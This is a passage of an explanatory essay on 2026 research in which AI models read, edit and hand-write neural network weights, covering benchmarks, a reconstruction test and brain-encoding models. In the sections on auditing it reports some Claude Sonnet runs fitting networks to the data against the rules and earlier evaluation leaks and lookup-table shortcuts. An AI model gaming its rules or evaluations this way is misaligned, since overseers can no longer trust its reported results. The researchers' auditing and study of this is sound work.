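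The test of intervention is whether someone can choose the right edit in advance. For Qwen, Astra chose the direction by reasoning and found the rest by testing. The outcome may have depended on luck, since Maier notes that a separate run with 25 batches of tests instead of 50 reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. The edit shows that the neurons' output along u affects looping. Nobody has used it to explain why Qwen starts to loop, or why reversing that output works better than removing it.

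Another of the MIT experiments comes closer to passing. A trained network drove a simulated car that had to back up before it could jump over a strip, and the car had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra received the network's 172,000 weights as text, along with a recording of one failure. It changed 3.5% of the weights in a single edit without running anything, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 tests. Astra must have worked out something true about how those learned weights control the car. Maier accepts the measurement but notes that it covers one task and one edit.

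In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objects to presenting these results as one ability. Astra repaired the car and named the games from raw numbers alone, in networks of at most 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs instead, and with Qwen it could also run the model. Honnibal argues that success at both kinds of task would suggest a deep grasp of weights only if Astra had used a single technique for both.

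Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher could have done all of it, and would have fixed Qwen by the same steps. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that the edit is equivalent to a special case of *steering*, an established method of pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction, and note that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. But they found that the short texts Astra invented gave a much better direction than Qwen's real answers did, so Astra improved on the usual method. That is good research, though it doesn't support the claim that Astra goes well beyond what people can do. Goedecke does grant that reading the game networks without a calculator took superhuman mental arithmetic.

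### Constructed and learned weights on a larger test

These experiments used only a few networks each, but two benchmarks are broader. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested the leading models on 42 tasks. The models could read small networks and write working controllers, but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, built a benchmark called WEBench, with 210 tasks on small networks. Astra could analyse the weights with Python and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train or fit anything. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts, or 83%. The results depended heavily on what determined the right answer:

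| What determines the answer | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Find the largest output a network can give for inputs in a stated range | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical assumption | Identify a planted fault of a stated kind | 256 of 271 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra can't see | Make a dog-breed classifier take one breed for another, without affecting the rest | 514 of 742 |

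Some of Astra's successes were on unusual designs, such as networks whose units follow sine waves or networks that run for a million steps, so it was not just recognising familiar cases. A person can check many of its methods, such as building counters using the Chinese remainder theorem.

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights, but 228 of those also depended on unseen data. A reader who understood every weight in the dog-breed classifier would still need to know what the photographs look like to predict how an edit would affect its accuracy. The benchmark is therefore not strong evidence that learned weights are harder to understand than constructed ones, because we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the weights themselves.

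Missing data does not explain the failures, however. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a failure only if they had shown that a solution was possible under the same rules, and programs of 2 to 30 lines solve most cases in five groups of tasks. In the failures they analysed, Astra had relied on a false assumption that it never checked. Sometimes it treated a nonlinear network as linear. That fails for a unit that outputs its total when positive and 0 otherwise. Totals of 1 and −1 give outputs of 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but the combined total of 0 gives an output of 0.

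Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani made tasks harder step by step to find where Astra began to fail, so the 83% is not a general measure of its ability. The figure also excludes 149 failures for which nobody had demonstrated a solution, and including them would lower it to 76%. They then gave seven other models 30 cases from the tasks where Astra had done worst. All the commercial models solved every case that used constructed weights. Across all 30 cases, GPT-6.2 Astra was much more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so some of the earlier failures reflected the limits of GPT-6 Astra rather than limits in what the weights contain.

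## Hand-written networks rebuilt from a 200-word description

The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Takehi and colleagues was readable, although nobody had required it to be. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does require readability. A language model writes a network's weights in code, without training, and revises them as test scores come in, but it must keep the network understandable to people. The team, from Microsoft Research and several universities, then applied the test of reconstruction by having one session of a language model describe each finished network in at most 200 words and a fresh session try to rebuild it from the description.

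### Writing, scoring and auditing

On most tasks the language model was Claude Opus 5.5, which could edit and run a single Python file. The file defined a small transformer and had an empty function for setting its weights. Claude filled in the function and ran the file to see how many of 200 examples the network got exactly right. It then revised the code and tried again, 30 to 50 times depending on the task. The researchers then scored the best network on examples Claude had never seen.

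The rules ban optimisers, fitting loops and any other training. Claude may change the network's design and write constants or lookup tables into it, but the network itself has to compute the answers. The software could not fully enforce these rules, so the researchers afterwards had a second language model check every saved version for violations. They also altered the task data and reran the code that sets the weights. If the weights changed, the code must have used the data.

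None of Opus's 1,334 versions failed this check, though 31 could not be checked. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the weights depended on the data in 84 of 1,341 versions, and another 215 could not be checked. The researchers excluded a Sonnet run that had fitted its networks to the right answers. The precautions were reasonable. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) studies hand-written networks that play unpublished games, and it notes that an earlier version of the project had recorded evaluation leaks, forbidden fitting and lookup-table solutions.

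### Finding a greatest common divisor

Opus made two attempts at each of 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplying, sorting digits and rewriting dates. All 26 networks got every one of 2,000 new examples right. Opus mostly used algorithms that people already knew. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, one network uses a version of Euclid's method that needs only subtraction. Any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference, so this step leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged:

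(A, B) → (|A − B|, the smaller of A and B)

The network repeats the step until the pair consists of the answer and 0. It does this with a block of three units, repeated 1,000 times. One way to build such a block is to have the units compute relu(A − B), relu(B − A) and relu(B), where relu turns negative numbers into 0. The first two add up to |A − B|, and the third minus the second is the smaller number. For 84 and 36:

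| Pass | A, B | relu(A − B) | relu(B − A) | relu(B) | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84, 36 | 48 | 0 | 36 | 48, 36 |
| 2 | 48, 36 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 12, 36 |
| 3 | 12, 36 | 0 | 24 | 36 | 24, 12 |
| 4 | 24, 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12, 12 |
| 5 | 12, 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0, 12 |
| 6 | 0, 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12, 0 |

Further passes leave the pair at 12, 0, so the answer is 12.

Someone who follows this can also see why 1,000 passes are enough. The inputs have at most three digits, and the slowest pair, 999 and 1, takes exactly 1,000. If an engineer widened the input to four digits without changing the block, the passes would run out with 1,500 and 1 reduced only to 500 and 1.

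Once a network worked, Opus used most of its remaining attempts to shrink it, on average from about 3,400 parameters to about 200. The instructions suggested the number of parameters as a rough guide to interpretability, but a smaller network can be harder to follow. For example, a smaller network for the same task replaces A with its distance from the nearest multiple of 64B, then of 16B, 4B and B, and then swaps the two numbers. If A is 84 and B is 36, the first two steps change nothing. The nearest multiple of 4 × 36 is 144, which is 60 away, and the nearest multiple of 36 to 60 is 72, which is 12 away. After the swap, the pair is 36, 12, and the next round gives 12, 0. This takes two rounds instead of six passes, but fewer readers would recognise it as Euclid's method.

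In the multiplication network, Opus set the attention scores to logarithms. Attention raises e to the power of each score, so this makes it multiply. The method needs such exact arithmetic that the network fails if the computer stores its numbers at ordinary precision. Lehmann found similar brittleness in 18 hand-written game players. Random noise of one ten-millionth of the weights' typical size cut their success rate from 51% to 31%, mostly by disturbing weights that should have been exactly zero.

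Other numbers in these networks are easy to explain. The network that finds a number's smallest prime factor has 65 units for testing divisors, one for each prime up to 316. Those primes are enough because the inputs are below 100,000, and every composite number in that range has a prime factor no larger than 316. For 3,127, which is 53 × 59, the units for 53 and 59 both respond, and the network keeps the smaller factor.

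### Judging a film review

Nobody knows an exact algorithm for deciding whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. For this task, Opus wrote 1,515 word patterns and gave each one a unit that detects it. An attention layer then checks for an earlier negating word such as "not" and reverses any positive evidence after it, so "good" counts against the film in "not a good film". It doesn't reverse negative evidence, so "not bad" would still count as negative unless one of the patterns covers the whole phrase. The last layer adds up the evidence.

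Another network sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, using a ranked list of about 400 patterns. For example, a question that starts with "where" needs a place as its answer. The network sorted 87.3% of new questions correctly. A reader can predict some of its errors from its description, such as those on long questions that begin with "what is the" and contain none of the listed nouns.

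These networks have about 190,000 parameters, far more than the arithmetic ones. Lehmann rebuilt 21 of the project's language networks, including some by smaller Claude models, and found that 99% of their weights were zero and 95% of the nonzero weights were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls such networks "programs in network form". They are easy to read but limited. Three of Opus's four language networks did much better than always giving the most common answer. The fourth, which judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, did worse than that baseline.

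### The reconstruction test

For each of the 17 tasks, a session of Opus 5.5 read the code of the best network and described it in at most 200 words. Two fresh sessions received only the description and the task, and each built a network. A control session received the task without a description.

| | Rebuilt from the description | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks | 100% | 100% |
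| Parameters on those tasks, compared with the original | 1.74 times as many | 2,043 times as many |
| Correlation of errors with the original's, on language tasks | 0.74 | 0.51 |

On the algorithmic tasks, size is a more informative measure than accuracy, because Opus could solve all of them without a description. For an original with 200 parameters, these ratios would mean about 350 parameters for a rebuilt network and about 400,000 for a control. The descriptions clearly conveyed how to build something compact. However, Opus might have found a compact design in some of the control sessions if it had known how small the original was. A fairer control would have given Opus the original's size but no description.

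The language tasks are a better test because the original networks make mistakes, and two networks that make the same mistakes are more likely to work the same way. The rebuilt networks lost an average of 1.4 percentage points of accuracy and shared more of the originals' errors than the controls did. On the question-sorting task, the control session wrote lists of rules with 207 million parameters, which could score better than the original.

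### Predicting what the brain does with a photograph

Mehta and colleagues also used the method to model the brain. Five people had looked at 25,052 photographs while a scanner recorded activity in their visual cortex. An agent running Gemini 4 Carbon wrote a program that turns a photograph into fewer than 10,000 numbers, called features. A standard procedure then fitted a linear model that predicts the activity at each small spot in the cortex from those features. This model is only partly hand-written, since the weights that connect the features to the brain come from data.

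After 600 rounds, the program had 865 lines and carried out 14 explicit computations. Most of the improvement came in the first nine rounds, when the agent used Gabor filters, a long-established way to detect edges at particular angles and sizes. Later additions measure how sharply contours bend, whether shading looks like a pit or a bump, and which patterns tend to occur together.

The researchers then froze the program and tried it on a separate set of recordings from four other people. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured activity, where 1 would be perfect:

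| Model | Early visual areas | Later visual areas |
|---|---|---|
| Best of seven older interpretable models | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Hand-written program | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| AlexNet, a trained network from 2012 | about the same as the program | 0.391 |

Even a combination of all seven older models reached only 0.283 in the later areas, some of which respond to faces and scenes. In those areas the program scored about a fifth lower than AlexNet, and the gap would probably have been wider against newer trained networks. Mehta and colleagues suspect that the program scores lower because it consists of many shallow computations side by side. Agents can't yet write deep hierarchies of features like the ones that training produces.

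A reader can understand each of the 14 computations without knowing which matter. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, average local shading accounts for 38% of the model's prediction. But when the researchers removed this computation and refitted the linear model, the squared correlation fell by only 1.5%, because the other computations carry much of the same information.

The program was also harder to put into words than the arithmetic networks. Four sessions rebuilt it from a 185-word description, and their versions averaged 0.451, compared with 0.488 for the original. That is 92% of the original score, but the best-known older model, Gabor filters with a correction for local contrast, reaches 88% of it. The rebuilt programs recovered only 37% of the original's improvement over that model. They had about a third as many numerical constants as the original, so a lot of fine adjustment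 was probably lost.

The description conveyed something specific, since the rebuilt programs' predictions resembled the original's more closely than an AlexNet layer's predictions did, even though the layer had similar accuracy. But after the researchers removed what the Gabor model could already predict, the rebuilt programs agreed more with each other (correlations of 0.77 to 0.83) than with the original (0.64 to 0.69). The sessions produced similar interpretations of the text, which differed slightly from what the original code did.

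### A flaw in the data, and a kind of fitting

Readable features were most useful when something went wrong. In another experiment, an agent predicted the brain activity of a person listening to stories. Its score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, above the 0.079 that the researchers got with GPT-2 XL, a trained language model. The new features recorded only how far into the story each word came. This led the researchers to a fault in the recordings, which start abnormally high and end abnormally low whatever the story is.

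A test on new stories would not have exposed the problem, because the jump appeared in them too. When the researchers cut the ends off the recordings, the same change to the model lowered its score on the new stories from 0.030 to 0.023. A trained network could have exploited the same fault, and that would have been much harder to notice.

A third experiment suggests that the rule against fitting may not fully prevent it. The agent spent 902 rounds writing features of sound to predict signals from electrodes in one patient's brain. Its final score was 0.065, just behind the trained speech model Whisper at 0.070. The features it added after round 170 improved its score for that patient but made almost no difference for five others. Keeping whatever scored best over hundreds of rounds had partly fitted the features to that patient's recordings, even though nobody had fitted them directly.

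### Does a good rebuild mean a good explanation?

The reconstruction test depends heavily on who does the rebuilding. Opus wrote the language and arithmetic networks, described them and rebuilt them, so the writer and the reader had the same background knowledge. A description can mention Euclid's algorithm without explaining it, because Opus already knows it. Two hundred words may be enough only for a reader who already knows most of what they refer to. Ahmed similarly warns that a model reading weights may recognise a familiar training setup and fill in the rest from prior knowledge.

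Lehmann's games reduce this problem because nobody had published them. Four leading models received each game's source code without the levels used for testing. When the models could design their own networks and revise them after feedback, the networks succeeded in 68% to 90% of attempts at the unseen levels. Python programs by the same models succeeded in 97% to 100%. When the models had only one try at writing a player, a network never passed the halfway mark on a game unless a program by the same model did too. The models therefore didn't need to recall a known solution, but the results still fit Maier's view of the Breakout network, that the model first devises a program and then translates it into weights.

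A network can also score perfectly on random tests and still make errors. One that fails on 0.15% of inputs would pass 2,000 random tests about one time in twenty. Multiplying two five-digit numbers allows 10 billion input pairs, and a network with that failure rate would get 15 million of them wrong. The greatest common divisor task has only a million possible pairs, so a computer can check them all. According to its own code file, the compact network gets every one right.

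*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a more basic objection about a different method, in which systems describe a network's activations in English and then turn the description back into activations. If a description reads "active on words like 'sorry', because the model is softening bad news", the first half may be enough for the reconstruction, in which case the second half could be false without lowering the score.

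Descriptions of whole networks are harder to get wrong in this way, because a false instruction would usually produce a different network. The objection still applies to the reasons a description gives. If a description says that the block repeats 1,000 times because 999 and 1 need that many passes, replacing that reason with a false one would not change the rebuilt network. Similarly, MYCIN's rules were enough to rebuild the program but did not explain why a child should not have tetracycline.

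Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change part of a system and check whether the explanation predicted the result. Lehmann did this with five of the hand-written game players, first writing down what should happen and then disabling parts that the language models had named. Of 17 predictions, 14 were right. In a maze game, switching off the channels that were supposed to spread outwards and find a path cut the success rate from 97% to zero. This is better evidence that a writer's account matches how its network works.

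Mehta and colleagues gave the descriptions only to language models, so we don't know how much people would learn from them. Anyone who had followed the worked example could say what the subtraction network would do with 1,500 and 1. The description of the multiplication network mentions sink keys, float64 and a "tropical decoder". Someone who didn't know what these are could still paste the text into a language model and get a working network back, but like Strevens's biology student, they would have a correct explanation without grasping it.
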